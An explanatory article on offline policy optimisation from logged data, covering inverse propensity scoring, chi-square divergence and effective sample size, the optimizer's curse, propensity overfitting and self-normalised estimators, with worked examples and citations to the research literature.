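# Why offline policy optimisation exploits estimator error, and how chi-square penalties, trust regions and pessimism counter it

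## Learning a policy from logged data

Offline policy optimisation means choosing a decision rule using only records of what happened under some other rule. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to collect reward, and is useful where trying out new rules on real people would be slow, expensive or dangerous. Hospitals hold years of treatment records, and online shops hold millions of records of what they displayed and who clicked. From such records an analyst can estimate how well a new rule would have done, and a computer can then search many rules for the one with the highest estimate. This search tends to select rules whose estimates are too high, so the chosen rule often does worse in use than its estimate, and sometimes worse than the rule that produced the records.

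### Contexts, actions and rewards

The simplest version of the problem is the contextual bandit. A system observes a context x, picks an action a and receives a numerical reward r. Its choice does not affect the next context. A policy assigns a probability π(a|x) to each action in every context.

Yahoo!'s front page in November 2009 serves as a running example. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes a panel with one prominent story, chosen from a pool of about 20 articles that human editors kept refreshing. For some visitors, the system picked the story at random. The context was what the site knew about the visitor, such as age and gender, the action was the article shown, and the reward was 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Ten days of this logging produced about 40 million events.

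The policy that collected the data is the behaviour policy, μ. Here μ is random choice. The target policy, π, is the one somebody wants to evaluate or improve, for instance "show the football story to visitors under 30 and the election story to everyone else". Its value is the average reward it would earn per visit, in this case a click rate:

V(π) = E_x [ Σ_a π(a|x) r(x,a) ]

where r(x,a) is the mean reward of action a in context x, and E_x is an average over visitors.

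Each event in the log contains one reward, for the article the visitor saw. If that was the election story, we can't tell whether the same visitor would have clicked on the football story. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, describe the same problem in medicine, where a patient's record contains the outcome of the treatment given but not of the alternatives. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, we can score every possible guess about a photograph once it is labelled "cat". Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, call logged data biased, because the actions μ favoured are over-represented, and incomplete, because there is no feedback on other actions.

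An A/B test, which runs π on live traffic, would measure how well π performs. But it needs fresh data for every candidate policy, so it cannot guide a search over thousands of them.

### Inverse propensity scoring

The log has the wrong proportions of actions for judging π, but the proportions are correctable. Give each record the importance weight w = π(a|x)/μ(a|x). A record of an article that π would show twice as often as μ did then counts double, and a record of an article that π would never show counts for nothing. The justification takes two lines:

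V(π) = E_x [ Σ_a π(a|x) r(x,a) ]

= E_x [ Σ_a μ(a|x) · (π(a|x)/μ(a|x)) · r(x,a) ] = E_μ[w r]

The final expression is an average under μ, and the log is a sample from μ. So the average of weight times reward over the n logged records estimates V(π):

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ_i w_i r_i

This estimator is called inverse propensity scoring (IPS). The propensity is the probability that μ chose the logged action. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) credits the estimator to Horvitz and Thompson (1952).

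IPS is unbiased because every term w_i r_i has mean V(π), so their average does too. This requires three conditions. One is that μ gives positive probability to every action π might take, since the second line of the derivation divides by μ(a|x). If μ never takes one of these actions, that action drops out of the sum, and the estimate in effect counts its reward as zero. More data does not correct this error. Swaminathan and Joachims note that when μ leaves some actions unexplored, it is easy to construct problems in which learning stays suboptimal however large the log grows.

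The recorded context must also include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. If a doctor gives a drug mainly to patients who look frail but doesn't record their frailty, reweighting the log by the recorded context can't correct the resulting bias. Choosing at random, as Yahoo! did, prevents this problem.

Finally, π must be fixed before anyone looks at the log, because the proof treats it as a constant. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill point out in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* that IPS can be unbiased for any given policy, but an optimiser still exploits its error in a finite sample because it chooses π based on the logged records.

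In practice, the method depends on someone having stored the propensities. In *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) released logs from ZOZOTOWN, a large Japanese fashion shop, that include the probability of each displayed item. They computed those probabilities by simulating the shop's recommendation policies.

There is decent evidence that reweighting works for a fixed policy. Li and colleagues kept only the events in the random log where π would have shown the same article, and averaged their rewards. When logging is uniform over K articles and π is deterministic, every kept event has weight K and every other event has weight zero. The average reward of the kept events is therefore IPS divided by the average weight, which is a self-normalised estimator. They compared it with the click rate of a policy that Yahoo! was serving live to other visitors over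 the same ten days. The two were very close on each day, even though the article pool kept changing in a way the theory does not allow for.

### How much a log is worth

Unbiasedness is a statement about the average over many imaginary logs. An analyst has one log, and the size of the error in it depends on how widely the weights vary. Two standard measures of the distance between π and μ describe that variation in different ways:

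KL(π‖μ) = E_π[log w]

χ²(π‖μ) = E_μ[(w − 1)²]

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence averages the logarithm of the weight over actions that π would take, while the chi-square divergence averages the weight's squared deviation from 1 over actions that μ took. Both are zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise.

Under μ the weights have mean 1, because Σ_a μ(a|x) · π(a|x)/μ(a|x) = Σ_a π(a|x) = 1. The chi-square divergence is therefore the variance of the weights. Expanding the square gives

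χ² = E_μ[w²] − 2E_μ[w] + 1 = E_μ[w²] − 1

and so the mean of w² under μ is 1 + χ². If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the variance of w r cannot exceed the mean of w², and the variance of the IPS estimate is at most (1 + χ²)/n.

The same factor appears in the effective sample size, the number of draws from π that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted log does. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, write out the derivation that the statistician Augustine Kong sketched in 1992 and arrive at roughly n/(1 + χ²). One computes the effective sample size from a log as (Σw)²/Σw².

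If a system logs uniformly over 100 actions and the target policy always picks the same one, the weight is 100 with probability 0.01 and zero otherwise. Its mean is 1 and its mean square is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, so χ² is 100 − 1 = 99. A thousand logged records then have an effective sample size of about 1,000/100 = 10, because only about ten of them involve the chosen action and the other 990 contribute nothing.

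Suppose the chosen action is an article with a true click rate of 5%. Each click on a matching record adds 100/1,000, or ten percentage points, to the estimate. IPS returns zero in about 61 logs out of 100, because they contain no such click. It returns 10% in about 30 logs and 20% or more in about 9. The average over all these logs is exactly 5%, consistent with the theorem, but no single log of this size can give an estimate of 5%.

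Even a large log can also contain few records that match a given policy. The ZOZOTOWN release includes 1,374,327 records collected while the shop recommended uniformly at random from 80 items, with a click rate of 0.35%. A policy that always showed one particular item would match about 17,000 of these records. At the average click rate, they would contain about 60 clicks, so the standard error of the policy's estimated click rate would be about 13% of the estimate.

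The effective sample size is a rule of thumb, and Elvira and colleagues criticise it fairly severely. Its derivation needs two rounds of Taylor approximation, and the result does not involve the rewards, so the same weights can be fine for estimating one quantity and very poor for another. The version people compute from the log also never drops below 1, even when the true variance is infinite.

KL is a much milder measure than chi-square. One inequality connects them. Since the logarithm is concave, E_π[log w] is at most log E_π[w], and E_π[w] equals E_μ[w²], so

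e^KL ≤ 1 + χ²

In the 100-action case the two sides are equal, with KL = log 100, about 4.6. They differ widely when a few rare actions carry very large weights. If μ picks some action once in 10,000 visits, π picks it once in 100, and the two policies split the rest in the same proportions, the KL divergence is only about 0.04. The chi-square divergence is about 0.98, nearly all of it from that single action, which is enough to halve the effective sample size. A small chi-square therefore guarantees a small KL, but not the reverse. *Importance Sampling* (2015) describes the difference in terms of the number of records needed for accurate estimates, which grows linearly with χ² and exponentially with KL.

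### Decisions in sequence

A bandit makes one decision and moves on. In a course of treatment or a long conversation each action changes the situation that the next one has to deal with. The context becomes a state s, and the data are trajectories: state, action, reward, next state, and so on for H steps. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's own transition probabilities. The transitions are the same under μ and π, so they cancel from the ratio, and the weight of a trajectory is

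w = Π_t π(a_t|s_t)/μ(a_t|s_t)

Multiplying the trajectory's total reward by this weight again gives an unbiased estimate, but the estimate can have high variance. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) shows that when the factors are independent and identically distributed, the mean squared weight for a product of d factors is the value for one factor raised to the power d. Jiang and Xie (2025) give the corresponding bound for policies in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. If the ratio at each step can be as large as C, the error of the estimate scales as the square root of C^H/n.

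Suppose there is one state and two actions. If μ chooses each action with equal probability and π always takes the same one, a trajectory of H steps has weight 2^H with probability 2^−H and zero otherwise. At 20 steps, only about one logged trajectory in a million has a nonzero weight. Smaller differences between the policies also compound. When μ splits the two actions 60/40 and π splits them 40/60, the mean squared weight is about 1.17 for one step and, by the exact formula in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018), about 2,200 for 50 steps.

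And yet the one-state problem is easy. Every trajectory keeps passing through the same state, and even a modest log contains plenty of examples of both actions there. Trajectory weights ignore this because they treat each sequence of actions as a separate case. Value functions make use of it. The action-value function of a policy, Q, is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following π from then on:

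Q^π(s,a) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t r_t | s_0 = s, a_0 = a ]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Averaging Q over starting states and π's first action gives the value of π. Moving π towards actions with higher Q improves it. When there is only one step, Q is the mean reward r(x,a).

This efficiency depends on assumptions. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) observes that with large state spaces, the exponential dependence on the horizon cannot be improved in general without further conditions on the problem. Methods that learn Q need such conditions on what the data cover and what functions the model can represent, and these are hard to check from a log.

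### What the optimiser maximises

The optimiser can therefore use a weighted average of logged rewards or a learned value function. The remaining option is to fit a reward model r̂(x,a) to the log by ordinary regression and score π by averaging r̂ over the actions π would choose. This is called the direct method in the bandit literature. In language-model training, the reward model is usually a network fitted to people's judgements of responses, and the policy is the language model.

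A reward model needs no propensities and avoids the enormous weights, but it can have errors that more data from μ will not correct. Dudík and colleagues point out that the model is typically fitted without regard to π, so it may be accurate on actions that π never takes and inaccurate on those it takes most often. They combine the reward model with importance weighting in a doubly robust estimator, which adds an importance-weighted average of the residuals r − r̂ to the estimate from r̂. This estimator is unbiased if either the reward model or the propensities are correct, though large weights can still make it noisy.

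When the policy is unrestricted, maximising a reward model means picking the action with the highest r̂ in each context. Aouali (2026) warns in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* that this can amplify estimation errors, as can maximising IPS. The policy can pick a poor action if the model overestimates its reward by a wide margin.

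## How choosing the highest estimate selects for error

Suppose an analyst estimates the values of many policies from one log and picks the policy with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is too high, even if every estimate is unbiased. A policy can rank first because it is good or because its error happened to be positive, and usually both contribute.

### The optimizer's curse

Two decision analysts, Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has a short proof. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest estimate and π* the policy with the highest true value. Then V̂(π̂) is at least V̂(π*), and V(π̂) is at most V(π*). Subtracting one from the other gives

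V̂(π̂) − V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − V(π*)

The right-hand side is the error for one fixed policy, which averages zero over many logs. The left-hand side is the selected policy's error, so its average is at least zero, and is above zero whenever an inferior policy is sometimes selected.

The overestimate grows with the number of candidates and the noise. If the policies are equally good and their estimates have independent, normal errors with standard deviation σ, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85σ with three policies, 1.54σ with ten and about 3.24σ with 1,000. If all 1,000 policies are worth 0.50 and σ is 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.82 on average.

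A standard argument shows how the excess grows with the number of policies, K. Write ε_i for the error of policy i and M for the largest error. For any t > 0,

e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ Σ_i E[e^(t·ε_i)] = K·e^(t²σ²/2)

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest of K positive numbers by their sum. Taking logarithms, dividing by t and setting t = √(2 ln K)/σ gives

E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln K)

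For 1,000 policies with σ = 0.1, this bound is 0.37 and the actual excess is 0.32. For a million policies, the actual excess is about 0.49. Searching a thousand times as many policies therefore raises the excess by only about half, whereas doubling σ doubles it.

Real differences between the policies reduce the excess. When three policies have true values one σ apart, the best one has the highest estimate 73% of the time and the average excess is 0.54σ. The original paper gave 0.22σ for this case because of a simulation mistake, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. The excess therefore shrinks more slowly than they first reported as the differences between policies grow.

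Shared errors also reduce the selection bias. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, each as likely to be overestimated as underestimated by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen option is overestimated 75% of the time. If the errors are identical, this falls to 50% and the bias disappears. Policies that mostly choose the same actions share most of their matching records, and hence most of their error, so a thousand slight variants of one policy produce only as much bias as a far smaller number of policies with independent errors.

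### When some estimates are much noisier than others

So far the winner's curse has affected only the estimate. When 1,000 policies are equally good, choosing the one with the highest estimate does not reduce performance. Even when the policies differ in quality, the one with the highest estimate is still the best guess if all the errors have the same spread and nothing else distinguishes the candidates.

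With importance weighting, the spread of the errors depends on the policy, because the possible variance of an IPS estimate grows with χ², which differs enormously between policies. Swaminathan and Joachims contrast a policy similar to μ, whose estimate has low variance, with one that picks actions μ rarely explored, whose estimate has high variance.

Suppose a news site logs 10,000 visits under a policy μ that chooses uniformly among 100 articles, with an average click rate of 5%. One candidate policy is close to μ but shows better articles slightly more often. Its χ² is 0.1 and its true click rate is 6%. There are 1,000 other candidates, each with a true click rate of 4%. Each assigns one article to each visitor, and any two rarely assign the same one.

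The near-copy's estimate has a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point, so it comes out close to 6%. A distant policy matches only about 100 records, so each click adds a percentage point to its estimate. It gets four clicks on average, with a standard deviation of two. The luckiest of the 1,000 distant policies typically gets about 12 clicks, which gives it an estimated click rate of 12%. The best distant estimate falls below 10% in fewer than one log in 1,000. The optimiser therefore picks a distant policy almost every time, and the site's click rate drops from 5% to 4%. Even with only ten distant policies, at least one would beat the near-copy's estimate in about four logs out of five.

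Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give a more extreme example that involves no importance weights. One action succeeds 99% of the time and appears 10,000 times in the data. Another 999 actions succeed 1% of the time and appear once each. The good action almost certainly has at least one recorded failure, so its observed success rate is below 100%. The chance that at least one of the others succeeded on its single trial, giving it an observed rate of 100%, is about 99.996%. Choosing the highest observed rate then selects an action that succeeds 1% of the time, even though most of the data comes from the best action.

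An inequality makes clear what has to go wrong. Since V̂(π̂) is at least V̂(π*), the loss from choosing π̂ satisfies

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)] + [V(π*) − V̂(π*)]

The loss is at most the overestimate of the chosen policy plus the underestimate of the best one. We don't know in advance which policy will have the highest estimate, so a guarantee has to limit the overestimates of all of them, but the underestimate of only one good policy. Buckman and colleagues prove a general version of this bound and conclude that a single large overestimate can cause a large loss. They also argue, without proving it, that real problems are often close to this worst case, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and a log contains little information about most of them. They accept that the bound is loose in some environments.

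To correct for this error, Smith and Winkler combine each estimate with a prior belief about the policy's value, which shrinks noisy estimates toward that belief more than precise ones. Suppose the analyst on the news site expects policies to have click rates around 5%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If the errors are roughly normal, the lucky policy's estimate shrinks from 12% to 5.4% and the near-copy's from 6% to 5.8%, so the near-copy ranks first. With a prior standard deviation of one point, the estimates become 6.4% and 5.9%, and the lucky policy ranks first again. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the prior should come from, and here the choice of policy depends on it. Ranking policies by a lower confidence bound does not require a prior.

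### Supervised and online learning

Supervised learning also has the optimizer's curse, and *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates it to ordinary overfitting. But an image classifier's accuracy on 10,000 labelled photographs has a standard error of at most half a percentage point, however unusual the classifier, because every photograph contributes to the estimate. For a policy that always picks the same action and succeeds half the time, an IPS estimate from 10,000 records logged uniformly over 100 actions has a standard error of about seven percentage points, because only about 100 of the records contain that action.

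For a finite set of candidates, *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning* (2024) proves that, with probability 1 − δ, the winner's estimate exceeds the best true value by at most

√( ln(K/δ) / 2n )

provided that each record contributes between 0 and 1 to the estimate. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 0.022. An IPS term can be as large as the largest weight, however. With uniform logging over 100 actions, rescaling multiplies the bound by 100, to 2.2, which is useless for a reward that cannot exceed 1.

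Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, divide a learned policy's shortfall into three parts to isolate the effect of seeing only the logged actions' rewards. Approximation error arises because the policy class may not contain the best policy, and estimation error because the contexts are limited and the rewards noisy. The third part, bandit error, is the difference in value between the policy learned with every action's reward visible and the policy learned from the log.

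One experiment measured bandit error by training large neural networks on 50 synthetic datasets, each with two actions and 100 training contexts. Networks that maximised the IPS estimate had substantial bandit error, while networks that predicted rewards by regression had almost none. The logging was uniform, so no weight exceeded 2, which shows that partial feedback can do damage even without large weights. Bandit error can also be negative. If the logging policy μ is nearly optimal and rewards are very noisy, the logged actions may be a better guide than the rewards, and overfitting to those actions can help.

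An online learner also sees only the rewards of the actions it chooses, but it can correct overestimates by trying those actions again. Suppose the news site deploys its lucky policy, which got 12 clicks from about 100 matching records, and serves it to 1,000 new visitors. About 40 of them click. The combined estimate is then 52 clicks in about 1,100 visits, or about 4.7%, and the site can switch to something better. An offline learner has to commit to a policy without this correction. Underestimates last longer online, because a learner that rates an article too low to show it collects no further evidence about it. For this reason, online algorithms often add a bonus to the estimates of uncertain options.

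*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes over-optimisation in language-model training from classical overfitting on similar grounds. The learner cannot directly evaluate the effects of its choices when the human-labelled data do not cover all the alternatives. The paper cites evidence that fresh feedback during training reduces the problem, though collecting it is expensive and often impractical.

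### Noise, missing coverage and misspecified rewards

Overestimates have several causes, and more data of the same kind fixes only some of them. In the news example, the cause is finite-sample noise. With 100,000 records instead of 10,000, the highest estimate among the distant policies would be about 6.2%, roughly the same as the near-copy's. With a million records it would be about 4.7%, and the near-copy would have the highest estimate almost every time.

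If more data isn't available, a held-out sample can still give an unbiased estimate of the chosen policy's value, because IPS is unbiased on records that played no part in choosing the policy. For the doubly robust estimator, both the policy and the reward model have to be independent of those records. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) explains that fitting only the reward model on separate records does not remove the bias. The policy has already selected cases whose recorded rewards were high by luck, and the estimator's correction term adds that luck back in.

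Missing coverage means that μ never takes some of the actions a policy would choose. The direction of the resulting error depends on the estimator. With positive rewards, IPS underestimates the policy's value, so the search may pass over the best policy. A reward model extrapolates from other actions, and the search will favour actions whose rewards the model overestimates. More records from μ do not help in either case, but even a few records from a policy that tries those actions would. When coverage is rare rather than missing, the error behaves like noise that shrinks very slowly as records are added. If μ takes an action once in 10,000 visits, a million records contain only about 100 examples of it.

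In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) distinguish "spurious correlation", where poorly covered choices look good by chance, from "intrinsic uncertainty", the log's lack of information about the best policy. A better algorithm can remove the spurious correlation, but they prove that no algorithm can eliminate the intrinsic uncertainty in problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

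A misspecified reward model can lead the optimiser to a bad action even with unlimited data and full coverage. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) constructs an example in which the action is a dose between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises linearly to its maximum at some dose t₀, then falls linearly to zero at dose 1. The log is infinitely large, with uniformly random doses and noiseless outcomes. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin. If t₀ is 0.99, the line's mean squared error is only about 0.3% of the squared maximum, but the optimiser picks dose 1, where the line predicts 99.5% of the maximum and the true outcome is zero. Splitting the data does not help, because each half produces the same line.

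Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations, in a setting where no assignment could raise the expected employment rate. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, then used the same models to optimise the placement of 1,000 more and to predict how well those placements would do. Gradient-boosted trees, the method used in an influential 2018 study of real placements, predicted a gain of about 60%. Two other kinds of model predicted smaller gains, which were also spurious. IPS was unbiased but too noisy to show whether there was a gain. The evaluation method can therefore produce large estimated gains where none exist, but this does not show that the real placement policies fail. The 2018 study's lead author and others have since produced estimates that do not depend on a fitted model, and Bastani and colleagues credit these with establishing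 real gains. Evaluating a policy with a fitted model is common. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that learned a policy from data and reported an improvement, 53 evaluated the policy this way, and 35 of those used the same model to optimise it.

Their simulation mixes several causes. The trees were unstable, which is a source of noise, while one of the other models could not represent the true outcomes. Regularisation, which shrinks a model's coefficients to keep them stable, can also create a bias that data splitting does not remove. This bias disappears as the data grow if the model is otherwise well specified.

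A reward can also measure the wrong thing. Huang and colleagues describe learned reward models as imperfect proxies for human preferences, so a language model's quality can fall while its score keeps rising. Click rate is also a proxy. If misleading headlines attract clicks, a larger log gives a more precise estimate of their click rate, and the optimiser picks them more reliably.

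## How a policy games an importance-weighted objective

An IPS estimate depends on the policy only through the probabilities it gives to the logged actions. If the policy class is flexible enough, an optimiser can raise the estimate by setting those probabilities separately for each record, without finding better actions. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, named this propensity overfitting. Unlike ordinary overfitting, where a model fits noise in the rewards, here the policy fits μ's random choices of action, and the estimate can exceed any possible reward.

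### Chasing and avoiding logged actions

Suppose μ chooses uniformly among ten actions, every record has a different context, and each reward is a coin flip, 1 or 0, unrelated to the action. Every policy is then worth exactly 0.5. Now take the policy that repeats the logged action wherever it paid 1 and picks a different action wherever it paid 0. On half the records the weight is 1/0.1 = 10 and the reward is 1. On the other half the weight is zero. The IPS estimate is

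V̂ = ½ × 10 × 1 + ½ × 0 = 5

This is ten times the true value and five times the largest possible reward. The usual warning signs are absent. With 1,000 records, the standard error computed from the log is only 0.16, and the effective sample size is 500, compared with about 100 for a deterministic policy chosen in advance.

A policy can exploit the IPS estimate even when contexts repeat. In Swaminathan and Joachims's example, contexts and actions are numbered from 1 to k. The action that matches the context has a reward of 2 (after converting their losses to rewards), and every other action has a reward of 1. If the n records contain l distinct contexts, some policy has an IPS estimate of at least kl/n. With 100 contexts, 100 actions and 1,000 records, this bound is about 10, although the best policy's true value is 2.

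Adding a constant c to every reward raises the true value of every policy by c, so it should not affect which policy is best. But the IPS estimate becomes

(1/n) Σ_i w_i (r_i + c) = V̂(π) + c·w̄

where w̄ is the average weight in the log. For a policy fixed in advance, w̄ is 1 on average. An optimiser can push it anywhere between 0 and 10 in the coin-flip case, and the constant determines which way it pushes:

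| Possible rewards | A policy with the highest IPS estimate | Mean weight | IPS estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Repeats every logged action | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 0 or 1 | Repeats logged actions that paid 1, avoids the rest | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| −1 or 0 | Repeats logged actions that paid 0, avoids the rest | 5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −2 or −1 | Avoids every logged action | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

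When all rewards are negative, a policy that gives every logged action zero probability gets an IPS estimate of 0, the highest possible. Swaminathan and Joachims pointed this out in their earlier paper on counterfactual risk minimisation, and noted that a variance penalty does not rule out such a policy because its estimated variance is also zero. They recommend subtracting the lowest possible reward from every reward before optimising. The zero that IPS in effect assigns to unlogged actions is then the worst possible reward, so a policy can't raise its estimate by avoiding logged actions, though it can still do so by favouring the logged actions that had high rewards.

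The sign of the rewards matters just as much with real data. For their second paper, Swaminathan and Joachims turned labelled datasets into logs. A weak model, trained on 5% of the data, assigned labels to each item, and the learner saw only how many of those labels were wrong. In one dataset, TMC, each item has 22 yes-or-no labels, and the weak model got 3.44 of them wrong on average. A learner that maximised IPS, with clipped weights and a variance penalty, got 2.15 wrong when the rewards were positive and 17.31 wrong, worse than random guessing, when they were negative. The mean weight was 2.80 with positive rewards and 0.000 with negative ones.

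### Self-normalisation and baselines

Swaminathan and Joachims's remedy was to divide by the total weight:

V̂_SN(π) = Σ_i w_i r_i / Σ_i w_i

The self-normalised estimate is a weighted average of the logged rewards, so it stays within their range, and adding c to every reward adds exactly c to the estimate. On TMC, the self-normalised learner got about 2.07 labels wrong whether the rewards were positive or negative, and its mean weight was about 0.94.

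In the coin-flip case, self-normalisation reduces the estimate from 5 to 5/5 = 1, which is still twice the true value. A policy also no longer gains by matching many records, because one that repeats a single logged action with reward 1 and avoids the other 999 also has an estimate of 1. When Swaminathan and Joachims dropped the variance penalty on TMC, the self-normalised learner got 3.61 labels wrong, slightly more than the model that produced the log. Dropping the penalty made little difference on the other three datasets.

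Self-normalisation can also create a new incentive for a policy to choose actions that μ never takes. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) observe that many real systems never try some actions, especially when there are many to choose from. Suppose a policy picks a logged action worth 0.8 with probability 10% and an action that μ never takes, worth 0.2, with probability 90%. Its true value is 0.26. In a large log, the numerator tends to 0.08 and the denominator, which is the mean weight, tends to 0.1, so the self-normalised estimate is 0.8. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes this problem for continuous actions logged within a fixed range. Moving the policy's probability outside that range shrinks the denominator and raises the estimate.

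There is a practical difficulty as well. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few records at a time, and no such estimate is unbiased for a ratio of two sums over the whole log. Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018), in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, found a way round this, which they call BanditNet. If we knew the mean weight S of the policy with the best self-normalised estimate, we could maximise the numerator alone, subject to w̄ = S. The Lagrangian of that problem is

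(1/n) Σ_i w_i (r_i − λ) + λS

For a fixed λ the last term is constant, so the rest is ordinary IPS with a baseline λ subtracted from every reward. A higher baseline leads to a lower mean weight. BanditNet trains one network for each of several baselines and keeps the network with the highest self-normalised estimate.

They tested BanditNet on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The action is a guess at the class, and the reward is 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise. The logging policy was wrong about 49% of the time. BanditNet's error rate was between 13% and 8.2%, depending on the size of the log, and with enough data it matched the same network trained on the true labels. Baselines between 0 and 0.2 worked well. A baseline of 1, which turns the rewards into 0 and −1, produced a network worse than the logging policy.

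Online reinforcement learning often uses the policy's own average reward as the baseline. Here that would be about 0.9, well outside the range that worked. The same baseline looks much better if the aim is only to evaluate a fixed policy. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that in large samples self-normalisation is equivalent to using V(π) as the baseline, and that the baseline with the lowest variance is

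β* = Cov(w, w r) / Var(w)

An estimator that uses β* is therefore at least as accurate as self-normalisation when the log is large. For a deterministic policy and uniform logging, β* equals V(π). So a baseline that works well for estimating one policy's value can work badly for choosing among many policies.

The mean weight is also a useful diagnostic. Joachims and colleagues calculate that in their experiment it should lie between about 0.974 and 1.026, and advise discarding any network outside this range. The coin-flip policy, with a mean weight of 5, would fail this test. But a policy could still pass by repeating the logged action in 100 of the 500 records with reward 1 and avoiding it in all 900 other records. This policy has a mean weight of exactly 1 and an effective sample size of 100, just as a deterministic policy chosen in advance would on average. Its IPS and self-normalised estimates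 are both 1.

### Policies that can fit every record

BanditNet's success on CIFAR-10 depends on a special feature of classification. Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain why by considering models flexible enough to maximise the objective separately at every record. Suppose that a context has two actions, worth 1 and 0.8. Both rewards are positive, so the policy with the highest IPS estimate repeats whichever action μ logged. They call such an objective action-unstable because the learned policy's choice changes with the logged action, even though the better action stays the same.

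Subtracting 0.9 from the rewards fixes the problem in this context, because only the better action then has a positive reward. In another context, where the actions are worth 0.5 and 0.3, subtracting 0.9 makes both rewards negative, and the policy avoids whichever action μ logged. Stability requires a baseline that lies between the best action's reward and all the other rewards in every context. Finding one is generally as hard as learning the rewards. In classification, one action has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, so any constant between 0 and 1 works.

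For two actions, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the learned policy loses on the logged contexts. Let τ be the smallest probability that μ gives to any action, Δ(x) the difference between the two mean rewards, and p_u(x) the probability that the objective is unstable in context x. Then the expected loss is at least

τ · E_x[ p_u(x) Δ(x) ]

In the context with rewards of 1 and 0.8, uniform logging gives τ = 0.5 and a loss of 0.1, because the learned policy picks the worse action half the time. The bound is largest under uniform logging, even though uniform logging is otherwise ideal for collecting data because it keeps the weights small.

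This result covers only the contexts in the log, and a model might still generalise well to new ones. For the simplest flexible model, which copies the choice made at the nearest logged context, the paper constructs problems where the loss persists even with unlimited data and noiseless rewards. It conjectures, without proof, that something similar holds for neural networks.

Their experiments support the conjecture. On CIFAR-10, they trained one network with rewards of 0.9 for a correct label and −0.1 for a wrong one, and another with 1.1 and 0.1. The second network had a much larger bandit error, even though the two sets of rewards differ only by a constant. A network that predicted rewards by regression did best overall, but with BanditNet's logging policy the network trained on 0.9 and −0.1 did about as well. These comparisons used one training run each. The authors also warn that regression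 may lose its advantage when μ leaves out some actions or when the model is too simple to represent the rewards.

### Avoiding whole contexts

Liu and colleagues show that the importance-weighted estimate of a hospital policy can rise because the policy's weights leave out the patients with the worst prospects, even though the policy can't choose which patients arrive. In their first example, all contexts are equally likely. In half of them, one action gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. In the other half, every outcome is bad, with half the actions giving −1 and the rest −5. The best policy is therefore worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0.

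Suppose there are 100 actions and the log contains 50 records with different contexts, 25 of each kind. The logging policy μ chose actions uniformly at random, and only one record has a reward of 1. The optimiser picks a policy that repeats the action in that record and chooses unlogged actions in the other 49 contexts. Only that record then has a nonzero weight, so the self-normalised estimate is 1. If the policy picks its unlogged actions at random, its true value is about −1.5, roughly the same as μ's. In contexts where μ logged a reward of −1, the policy avoids the best available action and may get −5 instead.

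Liu and colleagues split the self-normalised estimate into three parts to locate the error. Let p(x) be the share of records with context x, W(x) the share of total weight on those records, v(x) the policy's true mean reward in x, and r̄(x) the weighted average of the rewards logged there. Then

V̂_SN = Σ_x p(x) v(x) + Σ_x [W(x) − p(x)] v(x) + Σ_x W(x) [r̄(x) − v(x)]

The first sum is the policy's true average reward over the logged contexts. The second is the error from giving some contexts more weight than their share of the records, and the third is the error in the rewards within each context. In the example, the three sums are about −1.48, 2.48 and 0, so the whole overestimate comes from shifting weight between contexts. In the coin-flip case, they are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. All contexts there are equally good, so the whole overestimate comes from treating lucky rewards as typical.

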